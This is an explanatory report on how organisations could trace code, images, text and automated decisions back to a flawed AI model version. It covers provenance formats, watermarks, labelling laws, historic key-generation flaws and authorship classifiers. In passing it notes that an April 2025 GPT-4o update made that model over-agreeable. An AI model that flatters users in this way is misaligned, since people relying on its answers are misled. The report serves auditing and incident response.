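A common format would let one search cover code from many tools. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes one, published as version 0.1.0 in January and opened for comment. According to con/serve's *git ai*, Agent Trace's backers include Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules team. By April, Thoughtworks had seen early support for the format in Git AI and two coding agents, Cline and OpenCode.

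An Agent Trace record is a short text file with named fields. The specification's main example describes a commit that changed two files, and most of its fields appear here with the values for the first:

| Field | Value in the example | Required? | Use in a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `version` | 0.1.0 | Yes | Edition of the format |
| `id` | A unique code | Yes | Identifies the record |
| `timestamp` | 23 January 2026, 14:30 | Yes | Places the record inside or outside a flaw window |
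| `vcs` | Git and a commit hash | No | Connects the record to a commit |
| `tool` | Cursor 2.4.0 | No | Finds code affected by a fault in the coding program |
| `path` | `src/utils/parser.ts` | Yes | Identifies the file |
| `url` | Link to a conversation | No | Leads to the prompts and answers |
| `type` | `ai` | No | Separates human, AI, mixed and unknown origins |
| `model_id` | `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | No | Finds the model version |
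| `ranges` | Lines 42 to 67 | Yes | Identifies the lines |
| `content_hash` | `murmur3:9f2e8a1b` | No | Finds the same lines after they move |
| `metadata` | Confidence of 0.95 | No | Holds anything a tool's maker wants to add |

The specification also explains how to trace a line backward. Suppose a developer finds a bug on line 80 of `parser.ts`:

1. Run git blame on line 80 to get the commit that last changed it.
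2. Look up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line, and read off the model.

The ranges in the third step use line numbers from the time of the commit. If somebody has since added 30 lines higher up, today's line 80 was originally line 50, which falls between 42 and 67, so the model was the November 2025 snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked for line 80 would find no range and might conclude that a person wrote it. Running `git blame -n` prevents this mistake by also printing each line's original number.

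The query can also stop too early. If a colleague re-indents the line, git blame returns the colleague's commit. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from Claude Code had further edits, so this will happen often. An investigator may need to go back several commits to find the one where the agent wrote the line.

### Running the query forward

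The specification gives no procedure for finding all the code that a flawed model wrote, but its fields are enough to build one. A company with hundreds of repositories would have to:

1. Collect the trace records from every repository, including old branches.
2. Keep the records whose `model_id` matches the flawed version. If the fault was in the coding program, match the `tool` version instead.
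3. List the repository, commit, file and lines in each remaining record.
4. Run git blame on the current files to see which of those lines are still there.
5. Search for the content hashes elsewhere, in case somebody copied the code.

The fourth step could save a lot of work. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used code-checking software to find 484,366 problems introduced by AI-signed commits, most of them minor style and structure issues. Only 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. But customers may still run older releases, so a company that sells software also has to check those for the lines.

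The trace would often fail at the first step because Agent Trace does not specify where records are stored. They can be in local files, git notes, a database "or anything else". Investigators would have to know whether each team's tool had written any records and where it had put them.

The second step depends on a field that tools may omit. The specification's smallest valid record contains only a file name, lines 1 to 50 and the label `ai`. It names no model or commit, so it is no use for a forward or backward trace. The main example lists the second file's model as `openai/gpt-4o`, an undated name that OpenAI has used for more than one set of weights. Even with a history of which weights the name referred to, the timestamp is of limited help, because it shows when the tool wrote the record rather than when the model wrote the code, and a single commit can contain several days' work.

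Rebases and squash merges break the link that the third and fourth steps rely on. The record points to the old commit and git blame returns the new one, so a lookup finds nothing. Cursor says it expects implementations to handle this in different ways and is open to feedback. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an ID that survives a rebase, and Cursor lets Jujutsu users put that ID in the record. Most developers use Git and don't have this option.

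Content hashes are a partial substitute, since they don't depend on the commit. But a hash changes if anyone edits a single character in the range. The hash in the example also has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so comparing 10,000 suspect ranges with 10 million others would give about 23 accidental matches, which reviewers could quickly dismiss.

Agent Trace has no standard field for reasoning effort, system prompt or request ID, though a tool's maker could put them in `metadata`. Its `tool` version would at least have helped with the Claude Code bug that discarded the model's reasoning. The format also has a small mistake. Its rules require a two-number version, such as 1.0, but the specification's examples use 0.1.0, so a strict validator would reject them. This is easy to fix, but it suggests that the format was still young in January.

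### What signatures found in published vulnerabilities

Vibe Security Radar, a Georgia Tech tracker, traces vulnerabilities from their fixes to the commits that introduced them and relies on signatures to identify AI tools. A language model selects the security-relevant files changed by the fix, and git blame runs only on those. If this leads to a commit with an AI tool's signature, the model identifies the vulnerability and its cause from the fix, then judges whether the commit introduced it. This check removes commits that only touched the same file.

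The project counted 6 cases disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, bringing its total since May 2025 to 74, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The amount of signed AI code was also growing quickly, so the rise doesn't show that AI code was getting worse. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that, in projects with any signed AI code, its share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

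Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates that the true number of cases in open-source software is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. If so, the method finds about 11% to 19% of them. His estimate is an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw, an AI agent program whose developers rely heavily on AI. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the AI signatures.

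Georgia Tech SSLab's public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, later showed 78 cases, with coverage up to 24 March 2026. The researchers had scanned 46,831 advisories but found a fix for only 24% of them, so they could not check the rest for a signature.

Claude Code appears most often in the results. Zhao explained that this is mostly because it "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Ranking tools by their number of cases would therefore be seriously biased against those that leave signatures. "Always" is too strong, since users can remove Claude Code's trailer, and it was missing from nearly all the commits in which GitGuardian found Claude-like passwords.

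The dashboard attributes CVE-2026-33890 to Claude Code but doesn't give a model version. This vulnerability gave strangers administrator rights in a program called MyTube. If Anthropic announced a flaw in one version of Opus, the entry would not help MyTube's developers work out whether this vulnerability was an example of it.

### How much AI code carries a signature?

Researchers usually can't measure what share of a project's AI-written code is labeled as AI-written, because nobody knows how much of the code AI wrote. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an exception, a mathematics project in which AI sessions generated all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of them (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. At first, agents ran on the developers' own computers and committed under the developers' names. The team set up separate accounts and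 commit trailers only later.

This percentage comes from one project and may not apply elsewhere, but similar gaps probably arise the same way in other projects. The missing signatures were concentrated in the early months, so a search for a model the team used only then would have found little, while a search for a recent model could have found nearly everything. A company that knows how complete its records are overall therefore still doesn't know how complete they are for the period affected by a particular flaw.

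Studies of many repositories give a lower bound on AI use. Horikawa and colleagues examined 1,226 established GitHub projects and found signatures from five agents on about 6% of the commits made between June 2025 and August 2026. They left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. The remaining 94% have no recognised signature but may still contain AI code.

How many signatures a search finds also depends on where it looks. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories and identified 850,157 Claude Code commits by October 2025. If they had looked only for Anthropic's account as the commit's author, they would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. They also compared their counts with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025:

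| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Signed commits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the near-absence of Codex and Cursor from the commit record to squash merges, which erase the agent's name. Codex had opened pull requests in 84,704 repositories, but a search of commits found it in only 37 of them. If a Codex model turned out to be flawed, a company that searched only its commits could find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that little of its code was affected, so it should search pull requests as well.

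Many projects that use AI tools have no signatures. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found 4,738 repositories containing settings files for tools such as Claude Code, and 28% had no commit that credited an AI. Some of those developers may have set up a tool and barely used it. In *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), 29.5% of 14,300 commits clearly credited an AI, and the choice of tool was the strongest predictor of whether they did. Almost all commits in that sample mentioned AI in some way, so the share that clearly credit an AI is probably lower among all AI-assisted commits.

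Averages can also depend on very few people. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) measured how often contributors disclosed AI use in 2026. In one project, half of all commits disclosed it, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. The median quantum-computing project had disclosures on 0.43% of its pull requests, compared with 4.56% for the median of eight other scientific projects. All eight ask contributors to disclose AI use, compared with three of the eleven quantum projects, which may explain part of the difference. Even where projects ask, the rates look far too low to support a forward trace.

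### Does the model's name belong in a commit?

Some developers leave the AI's name out of commits on principle. Cockayne (2026), in *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, compares a commit to a signed contract, arguing that whoever approves a change should be fully responsible for it and that crediting a model as co-author blurs that responsibility. Cockayne tells coding agents not to add co-author trailers but credits them in documentation, which the article compares to film credits.

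Anyone searching for a flawed model's output needs to know what wrote the code, whoever is responsible for it. A credit in the documentation isn't enough, because it isn't connected to particular lines. Cockayne is right that a person should answer for the code, and a co-author line does suggest that the model shares the responsibility. The Linux kernel's rule meets both needs by reserving `Signed-off-by:` for the person who answers for the patch and `Assisted-by:` for the AI that helped. Neither trailer is proof, since people can type what they like, as Morrison points out about `Signed-off-by:` in a draft internet standard.

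Trying to identify AI-written code only after a flaw appears is unreliable. When Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits and had software guess which ones an agent had written, humans had written two thirds of those flagged by the best detector. They conclude that agents' makers should record attribution at the time of the commit, because nobody can recover it reliably afterwards.

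A developer who shares Cockayne's view could keep AI credits out of the commit message and store the model's name in a git note or an Agent Trace record instead. A company could also keep those records private, which would hide the model's identity from attackers.

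## What do images, documents and automated decisions record about their model?

Once somebody copies an image out of the program that made it, the image has no history like the one Git keeps for the files it manages. Companies therefore put information about an image's origin into the file, as signed metadata or a watermark, and have begun to do the same for documents. An automated decision, such as a rejected job application, may be only a changed field in a database, so the organisation that made it has to store the model's details separately.

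### Reading a C2PA manifest

The main industry standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls the metadata Content Credentials. A program that creates or edits a file combines statements about what it did with a hash of the file's content in a signed record called a manifest. If anyone later alters the file or the statements, the hash or the signature no longer matches. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trust in a manifest depends on who signed it.

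C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) includes a sample manifest for an image by a fictional company, Fabrikam. The last three fields come from a separate statement called the AI disclosure:

| Field | Value in the sample | Use in a trace |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | `c2pa.created` | Separates new images from edited ones |
| `when` | 15 March 2026, 14:30 UTC | Places the image inside or outside a flaw window |
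| `softwareAgent` name | Fabrikam AI | Finds the product |
| `softwareAgent` version | 2.0 | Finds the release of the product |
| `digitalSourceType` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Shows that a trained model made the whole image |
| `modelType` | `diffusion` | Gives the kind of model |
| `modelName` | Fabrikam AI 2.0 | Finds the model, if the name is exact |
| `modelIdentifier` | A web address ending in `fabrikam-ai-2.0` | Finds the model version, if each version has its own address |

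A company with 10,000 Fabrikam images could identify in minutes which ones came from a flawed release. However, `softwareAgent` gives the version of the product rather than of the weights. The version is also optional in an open-source C2PA library, as docs.rs' *Struct c2pa::ClaimGeneratorInfo* shows.

The AI disclosure could fill this gap, but its only mandatory field is `modelType`. Google's *ai_disclosure_assertion.proto* (2026), code that implements the disclosure, gives `c2pa.types.model.onnx` as an example of a model type. ONNX is a file format that many unrelated models share, so a provider could fill in the mandatory field without giving investigators anything to search for. Agent Trace, Cursor's format for code, also makes the model's name optional.

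OpenAI attaches manifests to the images it generates. *Content provenance*, its documentation for a tool that checks files for the company's marks, shows a sample result with the issuer, a timestamp to the second, and the model `gpt-image`. OpenAI has offered models called gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, so `gpt-image` looks like the name of a model family. The timestamp would still help identify the version if OpenAI published the dates on which it changed models.

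Providers could make manifests much more useful without changing the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* gives each manifest a label, typically a long unique code. A provider that logged these labels could publish the ones from the period affected by a flaw, as Let's Encrypt published serial numbers. C2PA also suggests custom fields for extra information, and one could hold a request ID.

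A manifest can also record how an image was made, including the prompt, reference images and numerical settings. C2PA's sample settings include a random seed, 50 steps and the name of the scheduler, the routine that controls how a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. If one scheduler was faulty but the weights were sound, that field would identify the affected images. Prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises companies to get the author's consent before including them. The numerical settings rarely raise this problem, so a company could sensibly record only those.

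Manifests can also mark which part of a file a model changed. C2PA gives the examples of a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle in a photograph and paragraphs 3 to 5 in the first section of a PDF. A reviewer could then check only three paragraphs of a long report, just as Git AI's notes narrow a review to ten lines of code.

When somebody edits a file, the editing program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. But C2PA lets a program shorten this history to a label showing that AI was involved, so a valid file may no longer name the model. A squash merge can similarly remove the model's name from a commit trailer.

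Manifests are better suited to backward traces than to forward ones. Certificate authorities publish their certificates in shared logs, but C2PA manifests normally travel with their files, so an investigator tracing forward has to gather the files first. A company can do this for its own archive, but nobody can do it for every copy on the internet.

### What fits in a watermark

An invisible watermark is a slight change to the content itself that software can detect. Any message it carries is called its payload. A zero-bit watermark carries no message, so a detector can only report whether the watermark is present. A payload of *n* bits can take 2^n values, so 16 bits can number 65,536 model versions. Another 25 bits could record the minute of creation over about 64 years.

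Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark has been applied to over ten billion images and video frames. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version for outside partners that holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. The other systems they tested held between 32 and 256 bits. Storing more bits makes the watermark either easier to see or easier to damage.

A 136-bit watermark could hold a 128-bit request ID, but a single misread bit would turn it into a different ID. After everyday edits such as cropping, compression and filters, Gowal and colleagues' detector read 99.59% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read all 136 bits correctly 0.9959^136, or 57%, of the time. The true figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in the most heavily edited images.

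Repeating a short version code is a safer use of the space. Under the harshest combinations of edits, the detector read 89.46% of bits correctly, so it would recover a single 16-bit code only about 17% of the time. If the watermark repeated the code seven times (112 bits) and the detector took a majority vote on each bit, it would recover the code about 95% of the time. This calculation again assumes independent errors, and clustered errors would reduce the gain.

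It is less clear whether anyone uses the payload to record the model version. Gowal and colleagues write that the payload lets SynthID serve different generative models and tell customers apart, so it evidently has room for a version. But SynthID adds the watermark after the model has finished the image, and the same watermarking program can serve any number of models. The watermark therefore carries no information about the weights unless somebody puts it in the payload. The strict versioning described in the paper applies to the watermarking program, because Google must still recognise old marks after improving it.

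Outsiders currently learn very little from a SynthID mark. OpenAI also puts SynthID in its images and audio, and its checking tool has fields for the model and the time, but both are empty in the documentation's example of a detected watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes the detector as showing whether OpenAI encoded the image. Somebody investigating one flawed image model would have to treat every OpenAI image without metadata as possibly affected.

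### Watermarks in text

Watermarks for language models work through the choice of words. According to OpenAI's help pages, its method, textGrain, makes several adjusted copies of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. Each copy favours different tokens, but together they average out to the original. A secret key determines which copy to use, and the model picks a token at random using that copy's probabilities. A detector with the same key then checks whether the text follows the pattern more often than expected by chance.

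The detector shows only whether a watermark is present. Similarly, Anthropic's key can show how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, according to the company's statement quoted in Android Authority's *How Claude watermarks text*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people also use Claude to proofread or translate, so a marked report may be almost entirely a person's work.

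*StealthInk* (2025), a conference paper on text watermarks, argues that tracing a text's origin requires a multi-bit scheme. tianpan.co's *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026) describes one, MirrorMark, which fits 54 bits into 300 tokens, enough for the version and minute codes above with 13 bits left over. The same article warns that extracting the payload of some 32-bit schemes takes hours, which might be acceptable for one disputed contract but not for a search through a million documents.

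A provider could identify the version from a zero-bit watermark by using a different key for each model version and testing a text against every key, but the extra tests would add false alarms. With 20 versions and a 1% false-positive rate per test, about 18% of unmarked texts would match at least one key. The provider would therefore need a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked texts.

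A text watermark would not help trace most of the flaws described earlier. OpenAI explains that the EU's code of practice on marking AI content does not require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens or in code snippets, because these offer too few choices of wording. Claude's guessable passwords and DeepSeek-R1's insecure code are therefore exempt. Anthropic is adding watermarks to models released before August 2026, so text that Opus 4.6 wrote during the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 presumably has none.

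Few deployers could run the search anyway. OpenAI gives research and academic institutions access to its text detector, but customers who turn on the watermark don't automatically get the detector. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and for selected companies that must check their own Claude outputs under EU law. These restrictions make it harder to learn how to remove the marks, but they also shut out the customers who would need the detectors to clean up after a flaw.

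### What survives uploads, edits and screenshots

Metadata is easy to lose by accident. OpenAI's *Supporting EU trustworthy AI ecosystem* lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots as causes. This list is based on experience, and OpenAI's help pages don't estimate how many files lose their metadata. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can remove or forge such signals with fairly simple tools, and that companies apply them inconsistently.

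Gowal and colleagues tested the SynthID watermark by applying 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs. Their detector found 99.98% of the marks at a setting that wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked images, and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best rival system found far fewer, 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, and the tests covered ordinary editing, not skilled attempts to remove the mark.

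Watermark detection is much less reliable for text. In OpenAI's test of the EU's 24 official languages, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, textGrain's detection rate ranged from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish. Even in Spanish, a search by watermark would have missed almost a third of the texts, and none of them had been paraphrased or translated. A stronger setting raised the lower rates.

Metadata may include a version number but is lost in a screenshot, while the SynthID mark survives the screenshot but typically identifies only the company. Deployers can preserve any version information by keeping the original file with its manifest, or at least copying the model fields into their own database, before publishing. A newspaper that did this could search its archive by version and then look for the published copies of each affected picture.

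### What labelling laws require

Most labelling rules are meant to help people recognise AI content, and they differ in how much they would help after a flaw is found. The EU's rules apply most widely. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them as artificial, according to Adobe's *The AI Watermark Paradox*. Systems already on the market have a transition period. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) explains that the marking must be reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible.

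WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the Commission published the voluntary code on 10 June, with one section on marking by providers and another on visible labels by deployers, for instance on deepfakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A zero-bit watermark like theirs can show that AI wrote a text, which is the subject of Article 50, but it doesn't identify the model version.

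California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure, as far as is feasible and reasonable. The disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026. The Act does not cover text, so it would not help trace code or written reports.

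China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a hidden label in a file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number. An investigator can't search for a model version using these details alone. But if the provider has logged which version produced the content under each number, it can publish the affected numbers, and anyone holding the files can check them against the list.

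| Law | What the hidden mark must show | What someone could find after a flaw report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the content is artificial | AI content in general, with no way to pick out a version |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider, system name and version, time, unique identifier | Images, video and audio from one system version or flaw window |
| China's labelling measures | Provider name or code, content number | Content from one provider, or from one version if the provider has logged the numbers |

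California's rule is the best of the three for tracing, but its version number is for the system, and a provider can change servers or settings without changing that number. For a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, the unique identifier would be more useful, because a provider could match it to whatever its own log recorded. China's content number could be used the same way. Both work only if the provider keeps the log, and none of the three laws helps if the mark has been removed from the file.

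### Tracing an automated decision

A decision can spread through an organisation without leaving a file that anyone could mark. The article *When an AI Hiring Note Has to Be Recalled* describes an apparently illustrative case. An employer's screening model misread an applicant's professional licence as expired because the certificate used an older state template, and recommended rejection. A recruiter noticed the error, deleted the recommendation and put the applicant back under consideration.

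By then the mistake had reached several other places. A hiring manager had the model's summary in an interview packet. Scheduling software, still using the old status, had not given the applicant an interview slot. The applicant tracking system, the database employers use to manage applications, had sent the reason for rejection to a reporting table, and an analyst had exported it for a compliance review. Someone had pasted a sentence from the summary into a chat.

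The recruiter fixed one application, but the model had presumably misread other certificates with the same template. Finding those applicants takes a search by model version, and the employer can only run it if it stored the right things at the time:

| What to store with each recommendation | What it would allow in this case |
|---|---|
| Returned model name, time and request ID | Listing every applicant the flawed version screened |
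| Version of the prompt or policy template | Telling a fault in the instructions from a fault in the model |
| The documents the model read | Narrowing the list to applicants with the older certificate |
| The recommendation itself and an ID for it | Connecting the original to its copies |
| What the recruiter did with it | Separating rejections that took effect from those a person reversed |
| A log of exports, messages and readers | Finding the copies and the people who relied on them |

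The third row can save the most work. Suppose the version screened 40,000 applicants, of whom 150 submitted a certificate on the older template. If the employer has the documents on file, it has to re-check only those 150 applications, rather than re-check all 40,000 or ask everyone to send their certificates again. The drawback is that the employer would hold a lot of personal documents, though it could reduce this by storing only the type and template of each one.

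The recruiter's first correction, deleting the recommendation from the applicant's record, also removed the evidence that this model version had handled the application. A later search of those records would miss the application unless the system had kept a history. The article recommends keeping the disputed output, marking it as replaced, and linking it to the corrected one. This is better than deletion, provided that the software also stops the old version from appearing in new packets and reports.

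Copies are harder to find the further they get from the database. A status field in another system is easy to find because it normally includes the applicant's ID. An interview packet in somebody's email can be found if it shows the recommendation's ID, which takes one line at the foot of the page. A sentence pasted into a chat has no ID, so investigators would have to search for its wording. They can't search for the impression that the summary left on the hiring manager, so the employer can only use its log to see who opened the packet, tell them it was wrong, and perhaps have somebody else make the decision.

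People also rely on these summaries more when they are busy. The article cites figures from Greenhouse, a hiring software company, showing that applications per recruiter rose from 146 a year in 2022 to 746 in 2025. A recruiter with five times as many applications has less time to check each recommendation or to reopen old ones when a flaw is found.

Employers usually buy their screening software, so the vendor may know which model version ran while only the employer knows who got an interview. The article suggests that the contract should require the vendor to list affected people on request. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, to be able to log events automatically. These logs help only if someone can search them by model version and match each entry to an applicant.

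Hospitals are better placed to trace a flawed model because American rules already put a software version in a medical device's identifier. A radiology department that stored its image-reading program's full identifier with every report, not just the part naming the product, could list all the scans that a flawed version had processed.

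## Can an artifact without a record be traced by its own features?

An artifact without a record can sometimes be traced by its own features. In two well-known failures of security software, the flaw left a mark on every key the software generated, and people could test for it years later. Model outputs also have recognisable features, such as certain ways of naming variables, but these are much weaker evidence.

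### Two flaws that marked their products

Secure websites and remote logins use keys that come in pairs, a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the owner keeps secret. In September 2006, Debian, a free version of Linux, shipped a change to OpenSSL, the library that generated many of these keys, to silence warnings from a memory-checking tool. OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data into a pool and computes keys from it. After the change, it mixed in the length of each piece of data but not the data itself (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009, *When Private Keys are Public*).

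The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number from 32,768 possible values that Linux gives to each running program. The key also depended on which of three types of machine generated it and which of three conditions a file of saved random data was in. That makes 32,768 × 3 × 3, or 294,912 possible keys of each length. Debian gives 98,301 because it leaves out process ID 0, which belongs to the system, and doesn't count the saved file. Either number is small enough for a computer to generate every possible key within days.

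Testing a key then means looking it up in the list. A match also identifies the type of machine and the process ID that produced the key, which is more than anyone could learn about a piece of code from most AI logs. Yilek and colleagues found weak keys on 751 of the more than 50,000 web servers they surveyed. Of the servers that were weak when the survey began, 30% were still weak almost six months later.

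The test still works. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) scanned 355,055 keys that organisations use to sign their email and found that 855 (0.24%) came from the faulty Debian software. Few of those organisations could have had a log showing how they generated a key in 2007.

The list covers only the key types and lengths that somebody has generated, and Debian warned that one of its testing tools could miss weak keys. The security advisory by Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, also told users to treat as compromised any DSA key they had ever used for signing on an affected system. DSA needs a new secret random number for every signature, and anyone who can guess that number can work out the private key. A DSA key generated on a sound computer could therefore become unsafe when used on an affected one, without the key itself changing. No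 test of the key would show this, so its owner had to know where it had been used.

The second flaw, known as ROCA, was in chips from the German company Infineon. An RSA public key contains a large number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out from a large number of sample keys that Infineon's library built each prime p with a formula:

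p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here k and a vary from prime to prime, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. M is a fixed number, and for the shortest keys it is the product of the first 39 primes, from 2 to 167. Multiplying two such primes gives an N whose remainder is also a power of 65537:

N mod M = 65537^(a+b) mod M

where b is the second prime's value of a. The test checks whether N has such a remainder. It needs only the public key and takes microseconds, because M has only small factors and a computer can solve the problem in small pieces.

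A simplified version of the test divides N by 11. The number 65537 leaves a remainder of 10, and its powers leave only 1 or 10. An Infineon N therefore always leaves 1 or 10, as a commenter quoted in TechBeacon's *ROCA encryption #fail* pointed out. An ordinary N can leave anything from 1 to 10, so about one ordinary key in five would pass by chance. When divided by 37, an Infineon N leaves only 1, 10 or 26. One ordinary key in 12 would pass that test, and only one in 60 would pass both. For the full test, Nemec and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at 2^−154. In practice, they had no misses among 3 million flawed keys and no false alarms among 1 million sound ones.

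Estonia has a public directory of the keys on its identity cards. The researchers tested the keys of about 10% of citizens and found that more than half of the keys on ordinary cards were flawed. About 800,000 cards had the flaw, according to the national authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November 2017. By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, and the state then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. Those two figures total nearly 800,000, which is more than the 760,000 suspended, so some holders had presumably renewed before the suspension.

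The flawed cards all dated from October 2014 to 25 October 2017, so Estonia could presumably list the holders from its own records once the test had revealed the problem. Nemec and colleagues could not survey other countries' cards this way, because those countries had no comparable directory. Searching by features requires access to the artifacts, so a company can scan its own code, but a provider can't scan its customers' private code.

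### Do model outputs have a mark like this?

Several research groups have trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a piece of code. A typical classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples and learns patterns in each model's code, such as how variables are named, how often comments appear and how deeply loops are nested. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) collected 4,000 C programs from each of eight models. Their classifier identified the right model out of five 95.4% of the time (20% by chance). It distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o, both OpenAI models, 97.56% of the time (50% by chance).

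These are good results for complete, unedited programs. But the training and test programs all came from the same 300 task templates, and a company's real code is much more varied. The classifier can also only choose among the five models it was trained to recognize, so it will always misattribute a program written by a sixth model or by a person.

*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also concludes that individual models leave distinctive patterns in the structure of their code. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that tries to separate what a program does from how its author writes, and suggests using it to investigate incidents. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, so it has classifiers identify only the model family, a group of related models with a common architecture and training approach.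 A family can include many versions, so identifying the family would rarely isolate a flawed one.

Editing makes code harder to trace. On CodeMirage, a benchmark cited by Bisztray and colleagues that covers code by ten models in ten programming languages, a detector scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling AI code from human code, but only 0.65 after another model had paraphrased the code. Naming the exact model is harder than detecting AI code, so performance on that task would probably fall at least as much. Deliberate disguise makes tracing harder still. In research on human programmers, which Bisztray and colleagues also cite, small edits designed to mislead two leading classifiers succeeded in 99% of attempts.

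A trace would usually also need to tell apart two versions of the same model, such as GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update that made it over-agreeable. Two such versions may be much more alike than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Training a classifier to do this takes many labelled outputs from the flawed version, and customers can't generate any more once the provider has withdrawn it.

### How many of the flagged files are true hits?

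Suppose a company has 10,000 files with no record of their origin, and a flawed model version wrote 100 of them. A classifier that correctly flags 95% of that version's files and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 95 of the 100 files and 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged files would have come from the flawed version.

The general formula is:

precision = (s × c) ÷ (s × c + (1 − s) × w)

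where s is the share of files from the flawed version, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and w is the share of other files that it wrongly flags. With c at 95%, the precision is:

| Share of files from the flawed version | Wrongly flags 5% of the rest | Wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

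A classifier that is 95% accurate in a laboratory test can be wrong about most of the files it attributes to a model that wrote only a few of a company's files. In the test by Bisztray and colleagues, each of the five models wrote about a fifth of the programs. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong answers, it would attribute about 1.15% of the other models' programs to any given model. If that model wrote 1% of a company's files, only about 46% of the files attributed to it would be its own, provided that nobody had edited the code and only those five models had written it.

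The search in the first example is still useful because it cuts the number of files to review from 10,000 to 590 and misses only five of the 100 that the flawed version wrote. Partial records can improve it further. If commit dates let the company discard everything written outside the flaw window, the flawed version's share of the remaining files might rise to 10%, and the precision to 68%. Even without the date filter, if two files are known to come from the same session, with the same model, and the classifier flags both, the chance that the flawed version wrote them rises from 16% to about 78%. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes on the two files are independent, which they may not be, since files from one project tend to share a style.

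### Identifying a service or a set of weights

Tests that identify the model behind a service, or check whether one set of weights derives from another, can be mistaken for attribution but serve different purposes. Bengio and colleagues list model identification, along with watermarking and content detection, among the techniques that can help researchers trace AI systems' outputs and study how the systems spread.

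Testing a service is different from testing its past outputs, as the ROCA flaw shows. *ROCA* (2017), the researchers' public notice of the flaw, advised owners of a suspect chip to generate and test a new key on it, and also to test the keys already in use. Both tests matter because an updated chip would produce sound new keys while its old ones stayed weak.

Sending test prompts to an AI service shows which model is answering now. Such tests can also show when the service changed models, or reveal that a reseller is offering a different model from the one it advertises. They can't identify which model wrote a contract last year unless somebody ran the tests then and kept the results.

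Comparing weights can show that a company's customised model descends from a flawed original, even if its documentation doesn't mention this. Investigators would then know to search for the customised model's outputs too, but the comparison doesn't find those outputs. It also generally requires access to both sets of weights, which providers of hosted models rarely give.

### When to search for the defect instead

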